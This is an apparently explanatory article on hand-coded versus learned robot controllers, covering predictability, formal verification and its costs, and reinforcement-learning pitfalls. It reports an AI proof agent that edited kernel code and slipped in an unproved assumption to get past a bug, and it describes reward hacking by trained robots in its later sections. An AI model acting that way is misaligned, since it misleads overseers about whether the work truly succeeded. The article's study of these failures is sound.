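# Learned and hand-coded robot controllers in safety-critical work: predictability and the cost of verification

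## What are hand-coded and learned robot controllers, and when is one predictable?

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The two main kinds are hand-coded controllers, in which engineers write the steps, conditions and thresholds themselves, and learned controllers, also called policies, in which a training process adjusts a neural network until the robot does the job well enough. The choice between them matters most where a mistake can injure someone or wreck equipment. People who work near such a robot want to know beforehand what it will do, and whoever approves it wants evidence that it will do so.

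Hand-coded and learned controllers both serve as a robot's control software. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines a robot as a system with actuators (such as motors) that performs physical tasks "by means of sensing its environment and a software control system". That software repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors. This cycle is usually called the sense-decide-act loop, though the "decide" step may be only a few multiplications.

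Control loops are often nested. The simulated robot in *POMDP-Guided Active Force-Based Search for Robotic Insertion* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) has an upper layer that determines 50 times a second which stage of the task the robot is in, and a lower layer that computes joint torques 1,000 times a second. A learned controller may replace only the upper layer, so "learned" doesn't necessarily mean that a network controls everything down to the motors.

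### Two ways to plug in a connector

Pushing a plug into a socket is awkward for robots because their estimate of the socket's position can be off by more than the fit allows, so they have to search for it. Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, cite position errors of around 2 mm for car connectors.

Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, hired outside robotics firms to solve a set of insertion tasks by conventional means, as a yardstick for their own learned controller. The hand-coded routine went like this:

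1. Move to a preset pose just short of contact with the socket.
2. Push straight toward the socket until the measured force crosses a threshold.
3. Keep the pressing force at a set value and the twisting forces at zero, and slide the plug around in a spiral.
4. Stop when the plug has moved forward by more than a set distance, which means that it has dropped in.

An engineer chose every number in that list. The spiral itself is two lines of arithmetic. In the version that *Interpreting Contact Interactions to Overcome Failure in Robot Assembly Tasks* (2021) prints, the sideways target at step j of J is

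x = (j/J) · R · cos(2πnj/J)

y = (j/J) · R · sin(2πnj/J)

where R is the widest radius of the search and n is the number of turns. Take a 5 mm radius, five turns and 100 steps. At step 40 the plug should be 2 mm from the starting guess, straight along the x axis, and anyone with a calculator can work that out before the robot moves.

Engineers often arrange such a routine as a state machine, a set of named stages with written rules for moving between them. The spiral version that Wang and colleagues tested has stages for approach, spiral search, insertion, finish, failure and reset. The rules depend on joint positions, joint speeds and the torques that contact produces.

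The learned controller that Luo and colleagues trained for the same job takes in the position and speed of the gripper, the forces and torques at the wrist and, in some versions, camera images. It outputs a velocity for the gripper, which a conventional lower layer carries out. It has no spiral and no force threshold for starting one, only a network of simple units between input and output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock give the example of a unit with inputs of 1 and 1, weights of 0.5 and a bias of 0.75, which outputs 1.75. The best insertion network that Kernbach and colleagues found has about 14.6 million weights and biases.

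Controllers differ in what they output. Kernbach and colleagues' network outputs a target force and torque. The controller in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which handles objects such as plugs and USB connectors, outputs a small change in the gripper's position and angle.

### Where the weights come from

A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. One method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The robot attempts the task, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the reward. Luo and colleagues used a simple reward of 1 if the plug ended up within a tolerance of its target and 0 if it didn't.

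Their method trains two networks side by side. One is the controller. The other, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. Write that estimate as Q(s, a). For each recorded movement, training pulls the estimate toward

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

which is the reward just received, r, plus the critic's estimate for the next situation s′ when the controller π picks the next action, scaled by a discount factor γ. Training also shifts the controller's weights toward actions with higher estimates. Over many attempts, credit for a seated plug spreads backward to the movements that led up to it.

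A robot that moves at random will almost never seat a plug, and without a success it has no reward to learn from. Luo and colleagues therefore started from recorded human demonstrations, and a person occasionally took over by remote control when the robot did badly. None of the reinforcement learning methods they tried without demonstrations solved the tasks.

Imitation learning drops the reward and trains the network to copy demonstrations. In Kernbach and colleagues' set-up a person steered the robot through 300 insertions with a six-axis hand controller, which took 68 minutes. Training then looked for the weights θ that minimize

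Σ ‖ f(recent forces and images; θ) − next demonstrated force ‖²

or, in words, the total squared gap between what the network f outputs and what happened next in the demonstration. (The final version predicts ten steps ahead, and the robot carries out only the first.)

That formula doesn't measure whether the plug goes in. One of their networks had a slightly lower copying error than another (0.0333 against 0.0342) but succeeded in only 80% of insertions, while the other succeeded in 96.7%. They suggest that failures come from rare moments, such as jams, which barely affect an error averaged over all moments. They concluded that they still had to test each network on the real robot.

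Many controllers combine the two approaches. In *Learning of Parameters in Behavior Trees for Movement Skills* (2021), the steps of a peg insertion are explicit in a branching plan called a behavior tree, and training sets only numbers such as the search speed. In *Learning-Based Strategy for Composite Robot Assembly Skill Adaptation* (2026), an engineered force controller handles the basic task and reinforcement learning adds a correction.

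### Five meanings of "predictable"

Whether hand-coded routines are predictable and neural networks are not, as people often say, depends on what "predictable" means. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, and it distinguishes foresight from hindsight. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the failure was predictable only if someone could have seen it coming. Being able to explain it afterward is not enough. For safety-critical work, a sensible definition of predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a controller will do in a given situation, including situations that nobody has tried.

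At least five narrower claims hide behind the word:

1. Repeatable: the same input gives the same output.
2. Readable: a person can find the reason for an action in the controller itself.
3. Bounded: someone knows that the behavior stays within stated limits.
4. Smooth: a small change in the input changes the behavior only a little.
5. Reliable: the task comes out right nearly every time.

A trained network with fixed weights is repeatable because it is a formula that always gives the same output for the same input. Luo and colleagues also removed the random noise that their training method normally adds to the robot's actions, partly so that behavior from training would recur in testing. The hand-coded spiral in *Interpreting Contact Interactions* adds a random wiggle to each movement to keep the peg from sticking, so judged on repeatability alone, the network is the more predictable of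 the two.

Repeatability is a limited guarantee, though. Lee (2021) points out in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how one defines the inputs. Kernbach and colleagues' network takes in the last ten time steps, so two moments with identical current readings can lead to different commands. On a real bench, the plug never sits in the gripper in exactly the same way twice. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that ordinary single-threaded programs are deterministic models, but that combining them with models of physical processes typically loses the determinism. Engineers can replay a logged failure through a fixed network and get the same command again, which helps with debugging, but they cannot count on the robot receiving the same inputs in future work.

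Readability is where the hand-coded routine earns its reputation. Why did the plug start sliding sideways? Because the force crossed the threshold in step 2. An engineer can print every multiplication inside a trained network and still have nothing that counts as a reason in this sense. So a fixed network can be perfectly repeatable and quite unreadable. The obscurity extends to the design process. Kernbach and colleagues compared 25 image-processing networks in the same insertion task. The best one seated the plug in 93.3% of trials, a larger network from the same family managed 26.7%, and they report that no theory explains why the winner wins. With some designs, merely changing the random seed for training swung the success rate enormously. (That is uncertainty about what training will produce. Each finished network is still a fixed formula.)

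Part of the balancing software for a Segway robot is an explicit formula: output = P × error + D × change in error, where P and D are constants. Attala and colleagues replaced this formula with a small neural network that has two inputs and one output, and described how to prove that the two agree to within a chosen tolerance. The robot would behave almost identically with either, but only the formula is readable.

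Explanations also may not always help people predict what a program will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports a study in which 200 people predicted the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of text. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how accurately people predicted its output. Extra randomness made the predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. Reading a one-line explanation of a text classifier is very different from an engineer reading source code, so the result applies only loosely here. It is still a reason not to treat a feeling of understanding as evidence that someone can predict a system's behavior.

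A robot's behavior can be bounded even when its controller is unreadable, because another part of the system can impose the limit. Kernbach and colleagues damaged no connectors in any trial, and they credit the conventional force controller beneath the network. But damage-free trials alone don't show that the behavior is bounded, because that requires an argument that also covers untested cases.

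Smoothness, meaning that a small change in input causes only a small change in output, is a different property. ISO/IEC (2023), in a standard that covers robustness assessment, sets separate criteria for stability and sensitivity. Hand-coded routines are not automatically smoother than learned ones. With a force threshold, a slight rise in force past the limit switches the robot from pushing to spiraling. Networks built from the simple units described earlier have no such jumps, but their output can change very steeply. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause an error, among the well-known weaknesses of learned controllers.

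Spiral search is also rather unreliable. In 600 simulated trials by Wang and colleagues, a plain spiral search succeeded 509 times. As they describe it, the search has no randomness and every stage has a name, so the routine is repeatable and readable, but it still failed about 15% of the time. The randomized spiral in *Interpreting Contact Interactions* succeeded in 34% of 100 attempts, even though the peg always matched the hole. An earlier hand-coded search by Kernbach and colleagues had a success rate of 76.7%.

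Either kind of controller can be reliable or unreliable. Wang and colleagues also wrote a more sophisticated hand-coded routine, which presses on the edge of the peg, senses which way it tilts and moves straight toward the hole. It succeeded in 596 of the 600 trials. Kernbach and colleagues' learned network averaged 92.8% across several connector types, which they consider too low for industry.

An unreliable controller can still be predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability because a failure may itself be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. For one of them, success depends in a simple way on how winding the road is, and for another on how foggy it is. For two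 others, any pattern is hard to find. If a robot misses the socket whenever the starting error exceeds 3 mm, a factory can measure the error first and call a person when it is too large. The factory can't do this if the robot fails just as often but without a pattern.

### What it means to verify a controller

Verification means showing, by proof, testing or both, that a system meets a stated requirement. The requirement must be specific enough to check, such as "the pressing force never exceeds 20 newtons" rather than "the plug goes in safely".

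Testing means running the controller and observing what happens. The 600 trials of the spiral search tested 600 different starting errors, and strictly they establish only what happened from those starts. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the requirement holds for every input in a stated range, such as every starting error up to 2 mm in any direction. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish it from falsification, which is a deliberate search for an input that breaks the requirement. Finding such an input shows that the requirement doesn't always hold, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that it does. Formal verification is also limited by Lee's point about models, because the proof is about a mathematical description of the robot and the socket, and the real plug may behave differently if that description has the wrong friction.

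Requirements come in two basic types. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and the 20-newton limit is one. A progress property, which computer scientists also call liveness, requires that something good eventually happens, such as the plug reaching full depth. Manganaris and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building that must never enter the conference room while it is busy and must at some point visit the break room. In the notation of temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", the insertion task becomes

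□ (force ≤ 20 N) ∧ ◇ (plug seated)

A robot can easily satisfy one half and fail the other. If it hovers above the socket forever, it never exceeds the force limit, but it also never seats the plug. Forcing the plug in makes progress but breaks the limit.

The two halves also call for different evidence. One recorded reading of 21 newtons refutes the safety property, but no finite recording can refute "eventually", because the plug might still go in after the recording stops. In practice, engineers set a deadline. Luo and colleagues allowed 10 seconds for each attempt at the standard connectors, and Kernbach and colleagues allowed 300 time steps, or 15 seconds. Engineers can refute a requirement with a deadline by timing an attempt. Logicians would strictly class such a requirement as a safety property, because it means that the plug must never still be out after, for example, 10 seconds.

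Wang and colleagues note that a search along a preset path, such as a spiral, is certain to find the hole if the path is dense enough. This argument covers the path's geometry but not the contact between the parts. In the experiments in *Learning of Parameters in Behavior Trees for Movement Skills*, a peg that pressed too lightly for its speed could jump over the hole. With randomly chosen search settings, the median success rate was 53%.

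## How predictable are hand-coded routines, and what does it cost to verify them?

Engineers can inspect a hand-coded routine piece by piece because they wrote it in pieces. A tester can list the plug-insertion routine's rules for moving between stages and try each one. The rule "If the force exceeds the threshold, start the spiral" has two outcomes, and two tests cover both. A reviewer checking the requirement that the pressing force stay under 20 newtons can read the line where the program caps the force. Kernbach and colleagues' network has no equivalent place to check among its 14.6 million weights.

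Changes to a hand-coded routine are also often local. An engineer who widens the search spiral from 5 mm to 6 mm leaves the approach stage unchanged, so retesting the search may be enough. Retraining a network can change every weight, which puts all the earlier test results in doubt.

Tests that try every branch of a program can still miss many combinations of branches. If a program passes through 20 two-way branches in a row, two well-chosen tests can take each branch both ways, but there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different routes through the program. The tests can easily miss a fault that appears only after a particular sequence of events.

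### Model checking a small routine

Manganaris and colleagues describe model checking as an exhaustive exploration of everything a discrete model of the program can do, so it covers every possible sequence of states. It either confirms that the model meets the requirement or returns a counterexample, a specific run that breaks it. The model consists of states, the permitted transitions between them, the starting states, and labels for the basic facts that hold in each state.

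Take a simplified insertion routine with five stages: approach, search, insert, reset and done. The robot must zero its force sensor before it pushes the plug in, so the model also records whether the sensor is zeroed. The rules are:

- Approach: zero the sensor, then go to search.
- Search: go to insert if the plug finds the hole, or to reset if time runs out.
- Insert: go to done if the plug seats, or to reset if it jams.
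- Reset: back the arm away, which spoils the sensor's zero, then go to search.

The safety property is □ ¬(insert ∧ unzeroed), meaning that the robot never inserts with an unzeroed sensor. The checker begins at (approach, unzeroed) and keeps a list of every state it reaches:

1. (approach, unzeroed) leads to (search, zeroed).
2. (search, zeroed) leads to (insert, zeroed) or (reset, unzeroed).
3. (insert, zeroed) leads to (done, zeroed) or to (reset, unzeroed), which is already on the list. (reset, unzeroed) leads to (search, unzeroed).
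4. (search, unzeroed) leads to (insert, unzeroed), which breaks the requirement.

The counterexample is the sequence approach, search, reset, search, insert. No test in which the first attempt succeeds would reveal it. Sending the robot from reset back to approach, where it zeroes the sensor again, fixes the problem. The checker then explores all five reachable states and finds none that violates the requirement, which proves that this model meets it.

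The progress property ◇ done still fails, because the robot can go from approach to search to reset and back to approach forever. The checker finds such failures by looking for a loop that never reaches done. If an engineer added a counter that made the robot stop and call a person after three retries, every run would end with either a seated plug or a call for help.

The counter increases the number of combinations in the model to 48, from six stages, two sensor conditions and four counter values (0 to 3). Adding a gripper with four states, a conveyor with five and a second identical robot raises the total to 48 × 4 × 5 × 48 = 46,080. In general, n components with k states each have kⁿ combinations, so ten components with ten states each have ten billion. A single 32-bit counter has more than four billion values. Many combinations can never occur, but the checker has to establish that. Engineers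 therefore usually leave detail out of the model, for example by recording the force only as "low" or "high".

Real robot software has parts that run in parallel. RoboChart, the modeling language that Attala and colleagues extended to include neural networks, represents these parts as state machines. Their Segway model has separate state machines for balance, rotation and speed. RoboChart diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning, so both model checkers and theorem provers can analyze them.

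### Proving that a robot can stop in time

A robot driving across a floor has infinitely many positions and speeds, so a checker can't list them. Theorem proving gets around this by reasoning with formulas that cover all the values at once. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. At each decision their robot may brake, stay put if it has already stopped, or accelerate along a new curve. It may accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is more than

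v²/2b + (A/b + 1) · (Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is its speed, b its braking power, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. The first term is the distance it needs to brake from its current speed. The second is the ground it covers if it accelerates for the whole of ε, plus the additional braking distance that the added speed requires. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with A and b both 1 m/s² and a decision every 0.05 seconds, the total is about 0.6 m.

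The proof works like mathematical induction. Its central claim, called an invariant, is that the robot's distance to every obstacle is greater than its stopping distance, v²/2b. This is true at the start, when the robot is still. If it is true before one round of deciding and moving, it is also true afterward, whichever permitted choice the robot makes. The claim therefore always holds, and the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Because the symbols can take any value, one proof covers every speed and every set of brakes. It also covers any control program whose choices meet the condition, so it covers far more than a test of one program on one robot.

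The claim is weaker for moving obstacles, because no robot can stop someone from running into it. Mitsch and colleagues prove that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. For this guarantee, the robot in their example needs about 1.7 m of clearance instead of 0.6 m if obstacles can move at 1 m/s. With 0.25 m of clearance in a doorway, its top speed falls from 0.61 m/s to 0.12 m/s. They also calculate that a robot that decides only every 0.1 seconds but has twice the acceleration and braking has a permitted speed of zero through the doorway when obstacles move at up to 2 m/s.

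A robot that only brakes is useless, but it satisfies the safety theorem because braking is always allowed. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved progress separately. Their first progress theorem shows only that some sequence of choices gets the robot to its target, not that the robot will make those choices. To guarantee arrival by a deadline, they had to restrict when the robot could brake. To prove that it can cross an intersection, they had to assume that the other vehicle never parks in the middle.

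The researchers measured the verification effort in proof steps rather than hours. KeYmaera carried out 85% of the steps automatically. People supplied the invariants, which the researchers describe as crucial, and simplified arithmetic that the tool couldn't handle.

### What the proofs have cost

Much fuller accounts exist for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the program that shares out a computer's memory and processor among all its other programs. Some robot builders now use seL4 as a base. The *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* include projects on a throwable reconnaissance robot and on military ground vehicles. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified seL4, reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and that the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof left out the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly.

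Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the work of designing and writing the kernel at 2.2 person-years. Proving that the code does what its specification requires took about 20 more. Nine of those went into general methods and tools, and 11 into seL4 itself. The whole project cost $362 per line. They estimated that a second kernel of the same type would take 8 person-years including the proof, or $127 per line, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a conventional high-security certification that provides less assurance. (An earlier paper from the project gave that last figure as $10,000, which they correct as a typing error.)

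Later proofs could build on the first one. Proving that one program can't alter another's data without permission took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of the estimated effort of doing it from scratch.

The work comes back whenever the code changes. Klein and colleagues reported these costs for seL4:

| Change | Size | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed-up | About 1 day to write | 2–3 days |
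| New, independent system call | 1 day to design and write | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Large new features, such as interrupts | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5–2 person-years |
| New kind of access right that broke existing rules | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

As the last row shows, the size of an edit is a poor guide to the effort needed to re-verify the code. That change took 17% as much effort as the original proof because it broke facts on which much of the proof relied. Similarly, moving the sensor-zeroing step in a robot routine is a one-line edit, but it affects every later stage that assumes a zeroed sensor. However, Klein and colleagues point out that verified code no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs.

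Moving verified seL4 to new hardware now takes less work. According to the *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts*, the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified seL4 rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and one new platform needed no work from proof engineers.

In 2026 the price of writing proofs dropped much further. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) directed AI agents that proved a theorem about xv6, a 6,657-line teaching kernel. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, excluding rented servers and the two researchers' time. The 26 updates to the proof for new versions of the kernel took a median of 35 minutes of agent time each, and the longest took 12.2 hours. The comparison with seL4 is loose because the kernels and theorems differ, but the time needed has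 clearly fallen from person-years to months. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4's proofs.

Deciding what to prove still takes a lot of work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts and found the agents poor at choosing useful abstractions. One agent, stuck on a bug it hadn't noticed, changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past it. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving power cuts was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. The proof checker had accepted the proof because it was logically valid. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how its author used AI agents to build and verify a system, down to the chip design, in five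 weeks. It similarly argues that AI has changed how much work it takes to produce proofs but not, by itself, how much it takes to trust them.

Published accounts of verifying industrial controllers describe the work more often than they report its cost. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe how to turn a safety requirement into a form that a tool can check. A safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and a specialist in formal methods writes it in logic. The three come from fields with different vocabularies, so misunderstandings are common and they often have to repeat the process several times. The paper is about neural controllers, but hand-coded ones need the same translation.

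None of these figures is the cost of verifying a robot controller. An insertion routine is much smaller than a kernel, so it should be cheaper to verify. But its requirements involve contact and friction, which are harder to specify correctly than the memory contents that a kernel's requirements mostly describe.

### Correct code that gets stuck

Hand-coded robots can still be unpredictable. A classic example is the potential-field navigator, which treats the goal as a source of attraction and each obstacle as a source of repulsion, adds up the forces and drives in the direction of the total. The program is only a few lines long, and its arithmetic is easy to check.

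Now put a U-shaped wall between the robot and the goal, with the open end facing the robot. Say that the goal pulls forward with a constant force of 1 and the back of the U pushes away with a force of 1/d², where d is the distance to it in meters. The total forward force is

1 − 1/d²

At 2 m from the back wall, the force is 0.75, so the robot drives on, and at 0.5 m it is −3, so the robot backs away. At 1 m the force is zero. On the center line, the two arms of the U push equally from either side, so their forces cancel. The robot therefore settles 1 m from the back wall or rocks back and forth around that point. To escape, it would have to drive away from the goal for a while, and nothing in the formula makes it do so.

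Koren and Borenstein described this trap in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (1991), after using such a method on their own fast mobile robot. They also reported that a robot may fail to pass between closely spaced obstacles, and may oscillate near obstacles and in narrow corridors. These problems come from the method itself, so debugging can't remove them. Programmers can add an escape rule, such as following the wall when progress stops, but they then have to check that the new rule doesn't lead the robot in circles. Learned navigators can also get caught in loops.

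The trapped robot's behavior is repeatable, its code is readable, and it never hits anything. An engineer could use the code and a floor plan to work out in advance where it will get stuck, but the code alone isn't enough. The robot's predictability therefore depends on how much people know about the place where it will work.

More complicated robots fail for more varied reasons. At the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, robots had to drive a vehicle, climb out, open a door, cut a hole in a wall and climb stairs. Human operators supervised them over an unreliable data link, and their controllers were largely engineered rather than learned. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018), by Atkeson and colleagues, who had competed, collects the teams' accounts. Three teams had software bugs that caused falls or poor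 performance, despite extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course. The winning team, from the Korean institute KAIST, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practiced with. Operators also made mistakes, and Atkeson and colleagues considered the interaction between people and robots the most cost-effective thing to improve. Because the competitors were explaining their own failures, their accounts are better evidence of what kinds of failure occurred than of how often each did.

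The two kernels also show how many bugs testing can miss, even in code that programmers can read line by line. Before Klein and colleagues began the main proof of seL4's C code, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. The proof uncovered 144 more, many of them simple slips such as typing errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 and its utility programs. One could make the system lose track of a file's disk record if two programs deleted and created files at almost the same time.

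Many robot failures in the field, such as a track coming off or a cable breaking, have nothing to do with the robot's decision rules, and a proof about the controller's code can't prevent them. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of ground robots in search-and-rescue and military use. The robots ran for between 6 and 20 hours on average before something failed. They date from the 1990s and early 2000s, so the figures aren't a guide to current robots.

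### When the model is wrong

Mitsch and colleagues prove that collisions never occur as long as the robot fits the model. Suppose engineers measured its braking power as 1 m/s² on a dry floor, but the floor is now wet and allows only 0.5 m/s². At 1 m/s, the robot needs a full meter to stop. The formula, still using 1 m/s², allows the robot to accelerate when the obstacle is about 0.6 m away. Even if the robot brakes immediately at that distance, it hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the braking value is wrong for a wet floor.

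They could have used the wet-floor value from the start, which would have made the required clearance about 1.15 m. The proof would still have applied, since it holds for any b, and Mitsch and colleagues proved further versions that tolerate errors in measured position and speed. But someone would have had to anticipate the wet floor to choose that value.

The stopping proof also assumes that the controller makes a decision at least every ε seconds. seL4's correctness proof can't guarantee this because, as Klein and colleagues note, none of the kernel's formal models represent time. A separate analysis has to establish how long the kernel's operations can take. The xv6 proof limits what the system may output but doesn't yet show that it will ever output anything.

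Kaashoek and Zeldovich also measured how well their model of the computer matched real ones. They ran 77 tests on a software emulator and two processor designs and found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but one of the more serious was that their model disk handled requests in the order they arrived, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They had to change the model and repair the affected proofs. The official description of the processor, which they had taken from the body that maintains the standard, also contained a bug. A digital computer is much easier to describe exactly than the contact between a plug and a socket as one scrapes across the other.

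In a keynote abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta warns that a system may remain unpredictable as a whole even when every component behaves as proven.

A partial remedy is to check the model while the robot is running. Mitsch and colleagues describe a monitor that compares successive sensor readings with what the model allows and triggers a safe action, such as stopping, when they disagree. On the wet floor, the monitor could detect that the robot is slowing down less than it should, but its safe action would be to brake, and the wet floor would weaken that braking too.

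## Why do robots trained by trial and error settle on poor strategies?

The potential-field navigator gets trapped because of a formula that an engineer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the engineer writes only the reward, and an algorithm searches for behavior that maximizes it. The search may stop too early, at a strategy that is better only than similar ones. It may also find the best strategy for a reward that doesn't match the job. More training can help with the first problem but tends to make the second one worse.

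### What training maximizes

Training tries to maximize the expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the controller, r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value. E is the average over starting positions and chance events.

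The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes policy optimization, a common family of training methods. The algorithm estimates the gradient of J, the direction in which small changes to the network's weights would raise J fastest. It then moves the weights a little in that direction and repeats the process. This can lead to a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, even though a very different setting would be better.

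Suppose a plug must clear a wall 10 mm high, and the controller has one adjustable number, the height to which it lifts the plug. Seating the plug earns a reward of 1, and each millimeter of lift subtracts 0.01 to discourage wasted motion. Ignoring the discount, the total reward is 0 for no lift, −0.05 for a 5 mm lift, and 0.9 for a 10 mm lift. Every small increase from zero lowers the total, so an algorithm that follows the slope never leaves zero.

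### Too little exploration

Training algorithms usually add random variation to the robot's actions so that it tries things the current controller wouldn't do. If the variation is too small, the algorithm may have almost no successes to learn from. When the lifting height varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 mm, about one attempt in 3.5 million clears the wall. With a standard deviation of 5 mm, about one in 44 does.

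Large random movements can break a real connector, and independent random noise at every step makes it harder to get a plug through a narrow gap. Luo and colleagues gave that as one reason for removing the noise from their robot's actions and leaving most of the exploration to human demonstrations.

The robot still got stuck sometimes because the plug slipped down outside the socket's side wall. To recover, it had to lift the plug, move it back over the socket and try again. But the all-or-nothing reward stayed at zero when the robot lifted the plug slightly, so it got no signal that lifting helped.

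A person took over by remote control and moved the plug back to a region where the robot had succeeded before. The algorithm stored the person's movements as if the robot had chosen them. Because the critic already gave high estimates to positions above the socket, one recorded lift was enough to raise its estimate for lifting. If the estimate above the socket is 0.9, for example, the update pulls the estimate for lifting toward 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, while the estimate for pushing against the wall stays near zero. About ten such corrections taught the robot to recover.

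Adding computing power doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, argue that with standard exploration methods, adding simulated robots eventually stops helping because the robots keep encountering the same narrow range of situations. They propose starting attempts in many different situations, with the gripper away from the part, touching it, holding it in the air, or holding it close to its final position.

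### Rewards too rare to find

Even a robot that explores widely may never find the reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a rare reward is often natural to specify but hard to learn from. If seating a plug takes ten correct moves in a row and a random move is correct one time in six, a random sequence succeeds about once in 60 million tries.

A robot is more likely to succeed by chance if it starts near the goal. When a plug is two moves from its seat, random moves insert it once in 36 tries on average. After the robot has learned those two moves, it can learn to reach that position from three moves away, then four. Yin and colleagues saw this backward progression even though nobody had programmed the order.

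*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) tested how much the near-goal starts matter when a simulated arm learns to put a rod into a hole. When training included every type of start, the arm succeeded in 96% of attempts that began with the rod lying anywhere in the workspace, but it never succeeded when the near-goal starts were left out. The researchers also made training favor starts from which the robot succeeded about half the time, since it learns little from starts where it always or never succeeds. On the hardest task, threading a nut onto a bolt, this raised simulated success from 49% to 90%.

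A simulator can instantly place a rod halfway into a hole thousands of times, but on a real bench somebody has to put it there each time.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Engineers often try to help a robot along with small rewards for progress. Take a robot that starts beside the socket, with a discount of 0.99. It receives 0.02 for every step it spends near the socket and 1 for inserting the plug, which ends the attempt. If it hovers forever, it collects

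0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

If the robot inserts the plug at step 50, it collects about 0.79 for staying close and about 0.61 (0.99⁵⁰ × 1) for inserting the plug, a total of only about 1.4.

Inserting at step T yields 2 − 0.99ᵀ, so every step of delay increases the total. Hovering is therefore the best possible strategy for this reward, not just a local optimum, and better exploration would only help the robot find it sooner. A deadline doesn't solve the problem, because with a limit of 200 steps, the best strategy is to hover until the last moment and then insert. Raising the reward for insertion above 2 does solve it, because delay then lowers the total. But the engineer has to notice the problem first, and real reward functions have many more terms.

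*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that in rewards written by language models, bonuses that repeat at every step can favor longer attempts or delayed finishing. The same problem appeared in a 1998 experiment that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving toward a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The rider went around in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters near the starting point.

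The reward may also come from a second neural network that scores the robot's performance. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward network called Robometer that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but wrong-drawer openings also rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers instead based the reward on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings hardly changed.

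Two ordinary checks did not reveal the fault. The success rate was rising, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. But in most failures the arm achieved little, which made them easy to score. Robometer did barely better than chance at scoring a success above a wrong-drawer opening. Opening any drawer scored as progress, so training turned low-scoring failures into both successes and wrong-drawer openings. The same happened on a physical arm, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. This is worrying for safety-critical work because a team watching only the success rate would see an improving robot.

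### Guidance that leaves the best strategy unchanged

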